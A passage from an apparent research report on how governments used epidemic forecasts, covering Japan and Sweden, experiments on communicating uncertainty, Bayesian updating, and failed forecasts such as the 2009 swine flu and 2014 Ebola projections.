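Officials sometimes resisted models from abroad. Interviewees from Malawi and Zimbabwe told Christen and colleagues that such models ignored local data and that nobody had consulted them. They had reason to be wary, since a model fitted to another country's contact patterns and hospitals can easily give misleading results.

The studies disagree about go-betweens, the people who turn modelling into language that ministers can use. Hadley and colleagues say a go-between inside government is critical when the modellers work outside it. In Britain, civil servants who had been modellers did this job. They agreed slide headings with Cabinet Office officials, assuming a minister might read nothing else. But in Owek's survey, both researchers and policymakers ranked face-to-face briefings as their most preferred channel and go-betweens as their least.

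The two findings may be consistent. A British civil servant who understood the models could answer a minister's questions much as a modeller could. A broker without that knowledge can only pass on a summary, and an official who doubts it must wait for a reply. In three of the five poorer countries that Hadley and colleagues studied, the senior modeller did the explaining, so officials had less need of an intermediary.

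Close ties do not make a forecast correct. British modellers sat on the government's main scientific committee in early 2020, and the plan to wait rested partly on their assumption that a suppressed epidemic would return. Olofsson (2025), in *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work*, recalls that during the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak, modellers persuaded Tony Blair's government to overrule its chief vet and kill the animals on every farm next to an infected one. Critics later argued that the models had relied on implausible biology and inaccurate livestock data. By the standards of these interviews, the modellers had done well, because they had reached the right people in time with an answer that officials could act on.

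### Japan: modellers inside the ministry

Japan had one of the closest relationships between modellers and officials in Hadley's study. A single team led by Kyoto University researchers did most of the modelling, and its members worked inside the health ministry during the first wave. The lead modeller explained the results to officials. Ninomiya, Kanamori and colleagues (2022), in *Integration of publicly available case-based data*, list the ministry's taskforce on infection clusters among their affiliations, alongside Kyoto, Tohoku and Tokyo universities.

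This closeness either did not last or did not cover everything. Fujii and Nakata, economists at the University of Tokyo, report in *COVID-19 and output in Japan* (2021) that by January 2021 epidemiologists were not regularly giving officials any outlook beyond the short term. Fujii and Nakata blame low spending on epidemic modelling before the pandemic. From 22 January, they published their own projections every week.

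Their model linked infections to economic output and suggested that lifting Tokyo's state of emergency too early could force the government to declare another, with more deaths and a larger economic loss. The short-term trade-off between health and the economy, over a few weeks, could therefore disappear over several months. They kept the model simple so they could update it quickly, and accepted that it could not explain how people would change their behaviour in response to a new policy.

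The government extended the state of emergency twice, from 7 February to 7 March and then to 21 March. Fujii and Nakata say their analysis gave an economic justification for patience. The press was reporting the analysis by early February, but the first official briefing they list was on 10 February, after the first extension had begun. Public health experts were also already arguing for caution. The analysis probably did not decide the first extension, though it may have influenced the second.

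There is better evidence that officials wanted the work. The economists briefed the prime minister's office in May and June 2021 and presented to a council of ministers on 30 June. By then they had estimated how the Tokyo Olympics would affect infections. They concluded that about 100,000 foreign visitors would have little effect on infections in a city of 14 million, and that the danger was how residents behaved during the Games. The economists started as outsiders but gained a hearing within weeks by answering questions the government was already asking.

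### Sweden: projections from outside

In Sweden, outside modellers had to persuade the Public Health Agency. By tradition, ministers do not intervene in the work of agencies, and during the pandemic they relied on this agency for recommendations. Its daily press briefings had up to a million viewers in a country of about ten million, as Olofsson notes.

*Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* (Adiga, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that projected about 40,000 deaths in Sweden if the country relied on social distancing alone, and 5,000 to 8,000 under stricter isolation. The model also projected that up to 6,000 patients would need intensive care even with modest distancing, when Sweden had about 500 intensive care beds.

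Anders Tegnell, the state epidemiologist, was unmoved by projections of this kind. The Independent reported that he had earlier admitted to being "a bit surprised" by the impact of the Imperial College report, and had noted that it was "not a peer-reviewed paper". On 14 April, 22 researchers attacked the agency's strategy in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, calling its leaders "talentless officials" and appealing to the prime minister. Tegnell replied that they had made fundamental errors, according to Research Professional News (*Anders Tegnell dismisses suggestions he erred on Covid-19 response*).

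Three days after the article, the agency announced an advisory group of outside experts. In *Evaluation of science advice during the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden*, Brusselaers, Steadson and colleagues (2022) write that the group included none of the academics who had publicly argued for a different approach, and that one member later said it never discussed the larger questions. They also write that the agency published no model code until 24 April, so outside scientists could not check its assumptions. Brusselaers and colleagues are severe critics of the Swedish strategy, and Olofsson warns against attributing the episode to the failings of a few officials.

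The agency had good reason to doubt the outside projections. The model that projected 40,000 deaths had matched reported deaths up to 20 April but was far off after that. But the agency's own models did no better. In *Computational models predicting the early development of the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden*, Gerlee, Jöud and colleagues (2022) compared projections from 2020 with what happened and judged the accuracy of only four studies acceptable. For intensive care in Stockholm, all four models fitted before the first wave peaked gave poor predictions, and two of them were the agency's. The agency had not put its own reports through a journal's peer review either, so Tegnell's objection to the Imperial report applied to them as well.

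Personal trust could explain the different responses in Japan and Sweden, but so could the forecasts' implications for existing policy. Fujii and Nakata offered the Japanese government an economic reason to prolong a measure already in force. The Swedish critics told an agency that its whole strategy was wrong and insulted its staff. Interviews held afterwards cannot easily show whether officials trust the people they already know, or come to know and trust the people who agree with them.

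### What interviews cannot settle

Hadley and colleagues left out countries that barely used modelling, so they cannot show whether close ties distinguished the countries that did use it. In three of their 13 countries they spoke only to modellers. Christen and colleagues recruited through professional networks, social media and a modelling conference, which probably brought in people who already thought well of models. The researchers acknowledge that politicians' own views may be missing.

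The wider literature has the same weakness. Of the 33 papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed, 31 were by modellers reflecting on their own work, and none objectively assessed whether the modelling had been useful. Modellers may not know whether their work was useful. The 27 scientific advisers interviewed during the pandemic for *Challenges to Evidence-Informed Decision-Making in the Context of Pandemics* (Vickery, Atkinson and colleagues, 2022) complained that governments were not open about how they made decisions. In Owek's survey, about a quarter of researchers said officials had used their results, and about a fifth of policymakers, only four or five of the 22 surveyed, said they had used such results.

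None of these studies tests whether better use of models saved lives. Owek and colleagues suggest that countries where governments worked well with scientists seemed to fare better, and give South Korea as an example. But South Korea is one of the two countries where Hadley and colleagues found modellers working in isolation. Its government may have worked well with other scientists, or the country may have done well for unrelated reasons.

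A better test would record officials' plans before they saw a forecast and their actions afterward. Researchers could do this during an outbreak or in a rehearsal for one. Christen and colleagues propose running assessments like theirs in both settings, though mainly to avoid relying on memory.

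## Does admitting uncertainty make a forecast easier to ignore?

Forecasters commonly worry that an official who hears "we aren't sure" will take it as a reason to do nothing. Researchers have tested this with experiments, which, unlike interviews, can show how the wording of a forecast changes an official's reaction.

Admitting uncertainty could affect people's trust in the forecaster, their belief in the number, and their decisions differently. A minister might trust a modeller more for giving a range, put less weight on the central estimate because the range is wide, and still order extra hospital beds because the top of the range frightens her. Researchers have studied trust far more than belief or decisions.

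### Trust in the forecaster

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, showed 1,122 people a short text containing a figure from an official report, such as an estimate that Britain had 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group saw only the figure. A second group also saw a range, which for unemployment was 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the figure and a sentence saying that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table gives each group's average.

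| | Figure only | Figure and range | Figure and doubt in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the figure | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the figure seem less certain but barely reduced trust. The sentence lowered trust in the figure by one point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point.

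Researchers summarise differences like these with a statistic called d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. The sentence lowered trust in the figure by 1.01 points, and the standard deviation was about 1.35 points, so d was 0.75. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person who saw only the figure would have about a 70% chance of being the more trusting. That chance would be about 56% if d were 0.2, which researchers usually call small, and 50% if d were zero.

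When van der Bles and colleagues pooled comparable groups from four online experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and trust in its source by only 0.03, a drop that could be due to chance. Stating the uncertainty explicitly in words lowered them by 0.55 and 0.21. The researchers suspect that people don't take a range as a sign of incompetence because it is precise. A range may also reduce trust less because people don't take in how wide it is. When the researchers doubled the width of the range around an unemployment figure, readers found the figure no more uncertain.

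A test on the live BBC News website in October 2019 gave a similar result. Some readers of an article on unemployment saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1% beside the rate of 3.9%. They noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

In the spring of 2020, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues tested how people in 12 countries responded to uncertainty in Covid figures (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). All 10,519 participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 need hospital care, and one group also saw a range of 10% to 34%. The range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. In a second experiment, with 2,309 people in Britain, a range also had little effect on trust when the figure was a projection of future deaths. Expressing uncertainty without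 numbers lowered trust more. However, an earlier experiment by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner found that people trusted scientists less when projected deaths were given as a range.

Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies found no effect. Only seven of the 28 had no major methodological flaw, but they led to the same conclusion. Most of the studies used invented communicators, which limits what we can learn from them about governments, since people have little trust to lose in an expert they have never heard of.

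Opposing effects can also average out to zero. According to *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, admitting uncertainty can make a source seem more honest and, at least to some people, less competent. An official who already knows a modeller is competent may mainly notice the honesty. That would fit Christen's survey, where many respondents in richer countries valued explicit uncertainty.

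### Missing knowledge and disagreement

Forecasters can be uncertain for different reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge or data, such as not yet knowing how many infected people have no symptoms. Consensus uncertainty comes from disagreement among experts, such as when two teams of modellers reach different answers from the same data.

Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined the results of 43 articles. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (d = 0.09) and had no reliable effect on people's attitudes to the subject, such as a new medicine. Reporting disagreement among experts made those attitudes slightly less favourable (d = −0.12) and had no reliable effect on credibility. Both effects are so small that a random person from the higher-scoring group would outscore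 a random person from the other group only about 53% of the time.

One explanation, which Guo and colleagues offer as a hypothesis, is that people may blame missing knowledge on the complexity of the world, which scientists cannot help, but blame disagreement on the scientists.

Reviews of individual experiments suggest more strongly that disagreement does more harm than other kinds of uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes work in which people found a source less credible when half the experts affirmed a link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. In the 48 experiments covered by *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, most of the negative effects came from disagreement and none came from numerical error ranges. But in the experiment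 reported in *Navigating doubt* (2026), uncertainty about a new medicine made people think it less effective and accept it less readily, whatever the reason for the uncertainty. The reason did not affect how credible they found the message either.

If disagreement does put officials off, forecasters can reduce the damage by issuing a joint statement of what nobody knows, much as Britain's modellers agreed on a common view before advising ministers. But a joint statement can hide how the forecasts differ. Suppose one team expects 2,000 to 4,000 hospital admissions a day and another expects 7,000 to 9,000. A combined range of 2,000 to 9,000 is accurate, but an official would probably take 5,500 as the most likely figure, though neither team expects it. The official needs to know which assumption separates the teams, because new data might soon settle it. Forecasters of AI risk disagree widely,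 so they would find it even harder to write a joint statement that was both honest and useful.

### How sceptics and believers react

Officials usually have an opinion before they see a forecast, and that opinion affects how they respond to an admission of doubt. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, asked 601 Americans how safe they thought Covid vaccines were. Each person then read a statement that vaccination was, or was not, linked to Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face. Half read a version worded as uncertain, with a reason for the uncertainty. A second experiment, with 1,001 Americans, used statements that hurricanes had, or had not, become more frequent since 1900.

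People tended to trust statements that matched their existing beliefs when those statements admitted no uncertainty. Admitting uncertainty lowered trust among people who agreed with a statement and raised it among those who disagreed. In the hurricane experiment, people's earlier beliefs then had almost no relationship to their trust. The vaccine experiment gave a clear result only for the statement that there was no link, perhaps because it had too few participants to test each statement separately.

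Van der Bles and colleagues found no such pattern when they tested migration figures on people with different views of migration. Dries and colleagues think the messages in that study may not have been controversial enough. In their own study, they also expressed doubt in words, which tends to have stronger effects than giving a range.

The hurricane experiment shows why trust is a poor measure of whether a warning has worked. People who read that hurricanes had become more frequent were less likely to believe it if the text admitted uncertainty, whatever their earlier view. Sceptics therefore trusted the source more but believed its message less. The effects on belief were small, but they suggest that a forecaster who admits doubt to a sceptical minister may earn more of her trust and still be less likely to persuade her.

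### How far a forecast should move an official

Believing an uncertain forecast less is often the right response, and statisticians have a rule for how much less. It is called Bayesian updating, and in its simplest form it needs four numbers. Two are the official's own best estimate and its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation and grows as she becomes less sure. The others are the forecast and the forecast's variance. The rule is:

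new estimate = old estimate + k × (forecast − old estimate)

where k = old variance / (old variance + forecast variance)

The weight k lies between 0 and 1. If k is 0, she ignores the forecast, and if k is 1, she adopts it completely. A precise forecast has a small variance, so it gets a large weight.

Suppose an official expects an epidemic to peak at 3,000 hospital admissions a day, with a standard deviation of 2,000. In thousands, her estimate is 3 and its variance is 4. Modellers then forecast a peak of 8,000. The table shows what she should believe if their forecast is precise and if it is imprecise. It also gives the chance that admissions will exceed the hospitals' capacity of 6,000 a day, assuming her uncertainty follows a normal distribution.

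| | Precise forecast | Imprecise forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the forecast | 1 | 16 |
| Weight (k) | 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 | 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2 |
| New estimate | 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 | 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 4 |
| Chance of exceeding 6,000 a day | 87% | 13% |

An official who moves only from 3,000 to 4,000 after the imprecise forecast is using it correctly, though she may appear to be ignoring the modellers. Giving both forecasts the same weight would be a mistake. If she set k at 0.5 for both, she would arrive at 5,500 each time, which is too low after the precise forecast and too high after the imprecise one.

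The official's confidence in her own estimate matters as much as the forecaster's confidence in the forecast. If her original variance had been 1, the precise forecast would have moved her estimate only to 5,500, because she would have thought her own estimate just as precise. So even a narrow range may fail to move an official who is too sure of herself.

### What officials did with new evidence

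Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested how closely people in government and development agencies follow this rule. They recruited 400 people, many of them at workshops where the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank paired officials with researchers to design evaluations of aid programmes. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers in government agencies, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. Few of the policymakers were senior, but senior officials often rely on briefings from people like them.

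Each person estimated how much a programme, such as cash payments to families, would raise school enrolment, and gave probabilities for the possible results. They then saw results from hypothetical studies and estimated again. The researchers randomly chose whether the new results were better or worse than the person expected. They also showed some people narrow confidence intervals, some wide ones and some none. Researchers usually report uncertainty with these intervals, which are ranges around an estimate that show how far off it could be.

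Good news influenced people more than bad news. Those who saw better results than they expected had about twice the odds of shifting their expectations more than halfway towards the results, compared with those who saw worse results than they expected. The typical policymaker responded as if the results were half a percentage point better than they were. The figure for the whole sample was about a quarter of a point, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

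People also paid too little attention to precision. Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical respondent reading six studies. Her 95% interval would be 2.2 percentage points wide, when the evidence justified 3.2, and she would think the programme about 9% more effective than the evidence warranted.

The evidence that people neglect precision is weaker than these figures suggest. Some of the statistical tests found no significant effect, and only 55% of the answers fell between the person's original estimate and the new results. The others moved away from the new results or overshot them. Some of those people may have struggled with the sliders for entering probabilities, but small departures from a rule are hard to measure when nearly half the answers don't fit it even roughly.

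Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although they said they knew less about the programmes. Under the updating rule, that certainty should have made them revise their expectations less. In the experiment they revised them more than researchers did, so their lack of familiarity may have mattered more than their stated confidence.

People may judge a study's precision better from its sample size than from a confidence interval. In another experiment, Vivalt and Coville gave 877 online workers tokens to spend on study results that would help them guess a programme's effect. Someone following the updating rule would have offered about 40 tokens for the most precise study and 5 for the least precise. For the most precise study, the workers offered an average of 22 tokens when they saw a 95% confidence interval and 26 when they saw the equivalent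 sample size. For the least precise study, they offered 17 for the interval and 15 for the sample size. They also offered more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval with the same information, which suggests that they didn't understand confidence intervals.

These workers were not officials, and sample sizes would be hard to use for epidemic projections anyway, because a projection can rest on thousands of hospital records and still be badly wrong due to one assumption about how people will behave. Modellers may find it more useful that, in a practice question about temperature, people at the workshops and agencies responded more to new information when they saw the range containing the middle half of the results as well as the confidence interval.

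All this evidence concerns programmes that officials hoped would work, not threats they had to respond to. The respondents may have favoured pleasant news, in which case officials would give too much weight to forecasts of a mild epidemic. Or they may have favoured evidence that their own field of work succeeds, in which case a health official might give too much weight to an alarming forecast, because it makes her department more important. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

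### One number or a range?

Vivalt and Coville did observe one real decision. They asked 308 people to divide a small sum between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and carried out one person's choice, picked at random. Some saw results for cash transfers with intervals of 2 percentage points either side of the estimate, and others saw intervals of 5 points either side. The wider intervals cut the share given to cash transfers by 8.4 percentage points and raised the share for research by 5.7 points.

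Waiting for more evidence is sensible if delay does little harm, as is usually the case for an aid programme. In a fast-growing epidemic, the evidence may come too late to be useful. So forecasters have some reason to fear that giving a range will encourage delay, and some would prefer to give a minister one number.

The economist Charles Manski has argued for years that analysts should not hide uncertainty. His *Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis* (2019) criticises "incredible certitude", the habit of making exact predictions that depend on unsupported assumptions and limited data. In an earlier passage quoted in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he says this tempts analysts because an impatient public rewards simple analyses that lead to clear recommendations. The columnist Mark Buchanan reports that Manski considers it psychologically naive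 to claim that people decide better if they ignore uncertainty, because people deal with uncertainty in many different ways. Buchanan adds that Manski thinks researchers make strong claims mainly to get attention.

False certainty can also make forecasts easier to ignore. A National Academies account of a talk by Manski describes "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions that analysts reach from different assumptions. An official who gets two such confident predictions can choose the one that suits her. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) applies the same criticism to the American climate debate, where mainstream scientists appeal to overwhelming agreement and a 2025 Department of Energy report firmly rejects the policies that follow from their work.

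Manski wants analysts to measure their uncertainty as well as admit it. Early in the pandemic he complained, in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, that people had acknowledged the uncertainties in words but had not measured them well. The trust experiments give forecasters another reason to follow his advice, because uncertainty expressed in words reduces trust the most and gives officials the least guidance on what to do.

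The case for giving a single number is strongest when a minister has to speak in public. *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy* reports interviews about the model behind proposals for a minimum alcohol price. One academic didn't expect ministers to announce "40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35". The academic only wanted them to acknowledge that the estimates came from a model, since presenting them as certain would invite criticism if deaths did not fall. That seems a reasonable standard for a speech, but the minister still needs to know the margin of error before deciding on the policy.

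The imaginary official with 6,000 hospital places shows why. Suppose she could prevent an overload with measures that cost a tenth of the loss it would cause. Under the cost-loss rule, she should act when the chance of an overload passes 10%. Before the forecast, the chance was about 7%, so she was right to wait. The imprecise forecast raises her best estimate only to 4,000, well below the limit, but it raises the chance of an overload to 13%, so she should now act. If she compared only her best estimate with the limit, she would do nothing. If the modellers had given her their forecast of 8,000 without a variance, she might have dismissed it or believed it completely, with no way of knowing which was closer to right.

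Uncertainty should make the official more cautious about expensive measures. If preventing the overload cost half as much as the loss it would cause, the precise forecast would justify the expense but the imprecise one would not. So the same wide range can be a good reason to refuse a lockdown but a poor one to refuse something cheaper, such as extra hospital beds.

Few officials will do this arithmetic, and Vivalt and Coville's results suggest that they would often misread the interval if they tried. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, on how the European Food Safety Authority assesses risks, offers a way round this. It answers the objection that decision-makers want to know whether a food is safe and have no use for a probability. Calling something safe implies an acceptable level of certainty, so if officials define that level, scientists can give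 them a yes or no. For the hospital official, the modellers could report that the chance of an overload is above her 10% threshold. But she has to choose the threshold, because otherwise the modellers would be deciding how much risk the country should accept.

Sometimes no threshold is needed, because every plausible number leads to the same choice. The NHS bed figures of March 2020 implied that hospitals would run out of beds even if the epidemic was far smaller than the worst case, so uncertainty about its size did not weaken the case for acting. In September, before ministers refused the circuit breaker, they heard doubts about whether it would work, and doubts of that kind directly affect the cost-loss rule. Two decisions are too few to show that doubt about a remedy discourages action more than doubt about a threat, but forecasters should make clear which they mean.

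Experiments on the public give mixed evidence on whether admitting uncertainty affects decisions. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* reports that people used public health information less when a label said the quality of the evidence was low or uncertain, even if the label gave a reason. But Guo and colleagues found that no type of uncertainty reliably changed what people said they intended to do. Vivalt and Coville describe the evidence on policymakers as sparse, and their own allocation exercise involved a small sum of somebody else's money.

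Most experiments also measured reactions immediately after people had read a message, while a government hears from the same experts for months. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study by Batteux and colleagues in which people first read a message about how well a Covid vaccine worked, and then learned that it worked less well than the message had claimed. Trust in the government's representative generally fell, but it fell less among people whose first message had admitted uncertainty.

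## Do experts lose their influence when a forecast fails?

A government that consults the same experts for years will see some of their forecasts miss badly. The table lists four well-known forecasts that were too high.

| Warning | Figure | What happened | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, Britain, July 2009 | Up to 65,000 deaths | 457 deaths | Wrong inputs, in a worst case that people read as a forecast |
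| Ebola, Liberia and Sierra Leone, September 2014 | Up to 1.4 million cases by 20 January 2015 | Under 30,000 reported cases in all of West Africa by the end of the epidemic | A scenario in which nobody changed their behaviour |
| Reopening, England, July 2021 | A peak of 1,000 to 2,000 hospital admissions a day | Below 1,000 a day that summer | People mixed less than the modellers assumed |
| Omicron variant, England, December 2021 | A peak of 3,000 to 10,000 hospital admissions a day | A little over 2,000 a day | Wrong input: the variant was milder than assumed |

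### Swine flu, 2009

On 16 July 2009 Britain's chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, told journalists that swine flu could kill 65,000 people in a reasonable worst case. Around 30 people had died by then, according to PharmaTimes' *Swine flu*. Deaths had reached 457 by March 2010, when ministers asked the physician Deirdre Hine to review the response. Her report, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (2010), explains much of what went wrong with the 65,000 figure.

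In their worst case, planners had assumed that 30% of the population, about 18.6 million people, would fall ill, and that 350 of every 100,000 patients would die. Williams (2010) reports that about 800,000 people fell ill. With 457 deaths, that gives 57 deaths per 100,000 cases. The worst case had 23 times as many cases and 6 times the death rate, and so about 140 times as many deaths. The actual death rate may have been lower still. Donaldson, Rutter and Ellis (2009), in *Mortality from pandemic A/H1N1 2009 influenza*, estimated 26 deaths per 100,000 cases in England up to early November, with a range of 11 to 66.

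Modellers could not have known this in July, because they did not know how many people had caught the virus. Many infected people had no symptoms, so nobody counted them, and many other people were already immune. If 10 people have died among 1,000 known patients, the disease seems to kill 1% of those it infects, but if another 99,000 people had it without noticing, it kills 0.01%.

Planners also chose the most pessimistic value for every input, and several of Hine's interviewees thought this made the combined result extremely unlikely. If a worst case has five independent inputs, each with a one in ten chance of being as bad as the planners assumed, the chance that all five are that bad is one in 100,000.

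Donaldson took care to say that the figure was not a prediction, but the public still got the impression that the government was predicting 65,000 deaths. Hine found that once the modellers had data from the first wave, they forecast the second wave very accurately. The government was still presenting planning assumptions and never used those forecasts in public, so people heard the 65,000 figure, which proved wrong, but not the accurate forecasts.

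UK planners continued to prepare for a worst case after a mild pandemic. In 2011 a committee of MPs complained that the worst case, although useful to the NHS, had led to sensational reporting (UK Parliament, *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies*, 2011). Two days later SPI-M (2011) discussed worst cases with members of a government panel on unlikely but severe events. According to a minister quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies)*, the panel thought worst cases essential for planning but suspected that the most likely case might be more useful to the public. In 2016 officials rehearsed for a flu pandemic that could cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths (UK government, *Exercise Cygnus Report*).

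Politicians seem to have drawn a different lesson. Dominic Cummings, formerly Boris Johnson's chief adviser, told MPs in 2021 that Johnson had dismissed Covid in February 2020 as a scare story and called it "the new swine flu", HuffPost UK reported. Cummings had fallen out with Johnson and wanted to damage him, but Johnson's own evidence to the Covid inquiry was similar. According to a report in Today in the Markets, Johnson said the government had given too little credence to forecasts because of a "fallacious inductive logic" based on SARS and MERS, two earlier coronaviruses.

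Both men were speaking with hindsight, and Johnson had reason to prefer admitting a mistake in reasoning to being accused of carelessness. Still, although they are hostile to each other, they agree that he discounted the warnings because earlier outbreaks had come to little. Neither blamed a modelling error. SARS and MERS barely affected Britain, and a minister could have drawn the same conclusion from them even if nobody had published the figure of 65,000.

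### Ebola, 2014

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that Ebola cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days. It projected that, without new measures or changes in behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015. The CDC's modellers thought the true number of cases was about 2.5 times the number reported, which raised the projection to 1.4 million.

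Long projections of this kind are extremely sensitive to the growth rate. In the 141 days between 1 September and 20 January, cases that double every 20 days multiply by about 130, while cases that double every 15 days multiply by about 680. An error of five days in the CDC's estimate of the doubling time could therefore have put its projection out by a factor of five.

In the same paper's hopeful scenario, 70% of patients received care in treatment units or other settings that limited the spread, and the epidemic was almost over by the same date. An official who saw both scenarios would learn how much the response mattered, but the headlines featured the 1.4 million figure.

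It is unclear how much the projection influenced the US government. On 16 September, a week before the CDC published it, President Obama announced a military mission to build treatment units in Liberia, though his officials may already have seen the figures. The failed forecast did not turn American officials against modelling, and in 2021 the CDC announced a new centre for forecasting outbreaks.

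### England's reopening and the Omicron variant, 2021

Ministers lifted most of England's remaining Covid restrictions on 19 July 2021. Modellers had told them to expect a wave of hospital admissions, but ministers reopened because vaccines had made infection much less dangerous. Reported infections fell almost at once. The European football championship had just ended, schools were closing for the summer, and people returned to their old habits more slowly than the models assumed.

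The government still acted on the next warning after this forecast failed. Over the autumn it had kept a set of milder measures, called Plan B, in reserve, and it introduced them that December when Omicron arrived.

In mid-December modellers published scenarios in which hospital admissions in England would peak at 3,000 to 10,000 a day unless ministers added to Plan B. The cabinet met on 20 December and added no restrictions. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland tightened their rules after Christmas.

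The scenarios had assumed that Omicron was about as severe as the previous variant, Delta. On 23 December UKHSA estimated that people with Omicron were 50 to 70% less likely to need hospital admission. Applying that reduction to the modellers' range gives a peak of roughly 900 to 5,000 admissions a day, which includes the actual peak. Modellers had published few mild scenarios partly because officials had not asked for them. Graham Medley, SPI-M's co-chair, told a journalist in a public exchange that decision-makers are mostly interested in situations that require a decision.

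Critics often cite the cabinet's refusal as proof that the modellers had lost their influence. Rishi Sunak, chancellor at the time of the decision, told *The Spectator* in August 2022 that he had flown home from California to argue against new restrictions. But when he gave that interview he was campaigning to lead his party, whose members disliked lockdowns. The refusal also has other possible explanations. Early reports from South Africa suggested that the variant was mild, and about a hundred Conservative MPs had just voted against part of Plan B. The government had also lost some of its ability to get people to follow rules. BBC News, reporting the Covid inquiry's findings, cites polling in which almost half of people said they were unlikely to follow Christmas restrictions because of events in Downing Street, where staff had held parties during lockdown. Under the cost-loss rule, lower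 expected compliance weakened the case for new restrictions.

### Telling an error from a success

A self-defeating forecast turns out wrong because people acted on it. The forecaster has then done exactly what she was supposed to do, but the record looks the same as it would if she had blundered. The reason is that the gap between a forecast and the outcome has two parts:

forecast − outcome = (forecast − what would have happened without a response) + (what would have happened without a response − outcome)

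The gap between a forecast and the outcome has two parts, the forecaster's error and the effect of the response. Suppose modellers warn of 100,000 cases, the government acts, and 10,000 occur. If there would have been 100,000 cases without the response, the modellers were right and the response prevented 90,000. If there would have been only 12,000, the modellers were wrong by 88,000 and the response prevented 2,000. Nobody can observe how many cases there would have been without the response, so somebody has to estimate it with a model. Often the same team does this with the same model, and people who distrusted the forecast have no reason to trust the estimate.

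Timing can help show why a forecast failed. In Liberia new cases were already levelling off when the CDC published its projection, and they fell through October. The first treatment units built by the American mission opened in November. The epidemic itself had led Liberians to begin changing how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. The projection failed there because it wrongly assumed that behaviour would not change, and it would have failed even if the CDC had never released it. In Sierra Leone, cases went on rising until about the end of November and foreign help arrived in time to matter, so part of the gap between projected and actual cases there may reflect the success of the response.

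England added no legal restrictions after 20 December 2021, so new laws cannot explain why its hospital admissions stayed below the scenarios. People may have cancelled parties out of caution, some perhaps because the scenarios frightened them. But Omicron's lower severity is enough to account for most of the gap, so the scenarios were probably wrong mainly because they overestimated severity, not because people reacted to them.

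A modeller who wants credit for a self-defeating forecast therefore has to state in advance what government response it assumes. If she publishes one curve for no response and another for the response the government then chooses, people can at least check the second curve against what happens.

### How people judge a forecaster who was wrong

It is reasonable for experts to lose some influence after a failed forecast, but how much depends on what they claimed. A forecaster who says that a flood will come is wrong if it doesn't. If she instead gives a 20% chance of a flood and none comes, that is almost no evidence against her. Even ten such forecasts on separate occasions, with no flood at all, are only mild evidence against her, because an accurate forecaster would get that result about 11% of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times).

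Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested whether people reason this way. They had 240 American students play 100 rounds of a game based on the cost-loss rule. In one version, a player could pay 75 tokens to be safe or risk losing 100, so paying was the better choice only when the chance of loss exceeded 75%. That chance changed every round and averaged 50%, so a player who knew nothing else should take the risk. Each round, some players saw only the chance of loss, some only advice on whether to pay, some both and some neither. The table shows how often players in this version made the better choice.

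| | Neither | Advice only | Probability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds when it was better to pay | 22% | 62% | 88% | 82% |
| Rounds when it was better to take the risk | 77% | 86% | 81% | 83% |

Advice worked well when it matched what players would have done anyway. When it was to do something unusual, they followed it much less often than they acted on a probability. Bolton and Katok attribute much of this difference to earlier misses. Their estimates imply that each wrong forecast, whether a false alarm or an unexpected loss, lowered the odds of a player heeding the next call for unusual action by about 5% if she could see probabilities and about 9% if she had only advice.

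In another version safety cost only 25 tokens, so a player without a forecast should pay every time. Earlier misses made players in this version less willing to follow a forecast that it was safe to stop paying. In both versions, then, players who distrusted the forecasts fell back on their usual choice. A minister who distrusts modellers would likewise do nothing if no restrictions were in place, but one who had already closed the schools might keep them closed after modellers say that they can open.

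Bolton and Katok explained to a second group of 118 students how the advice was calculated. This slightly reduced the effect of false alarms but did not significantly improve decisions.

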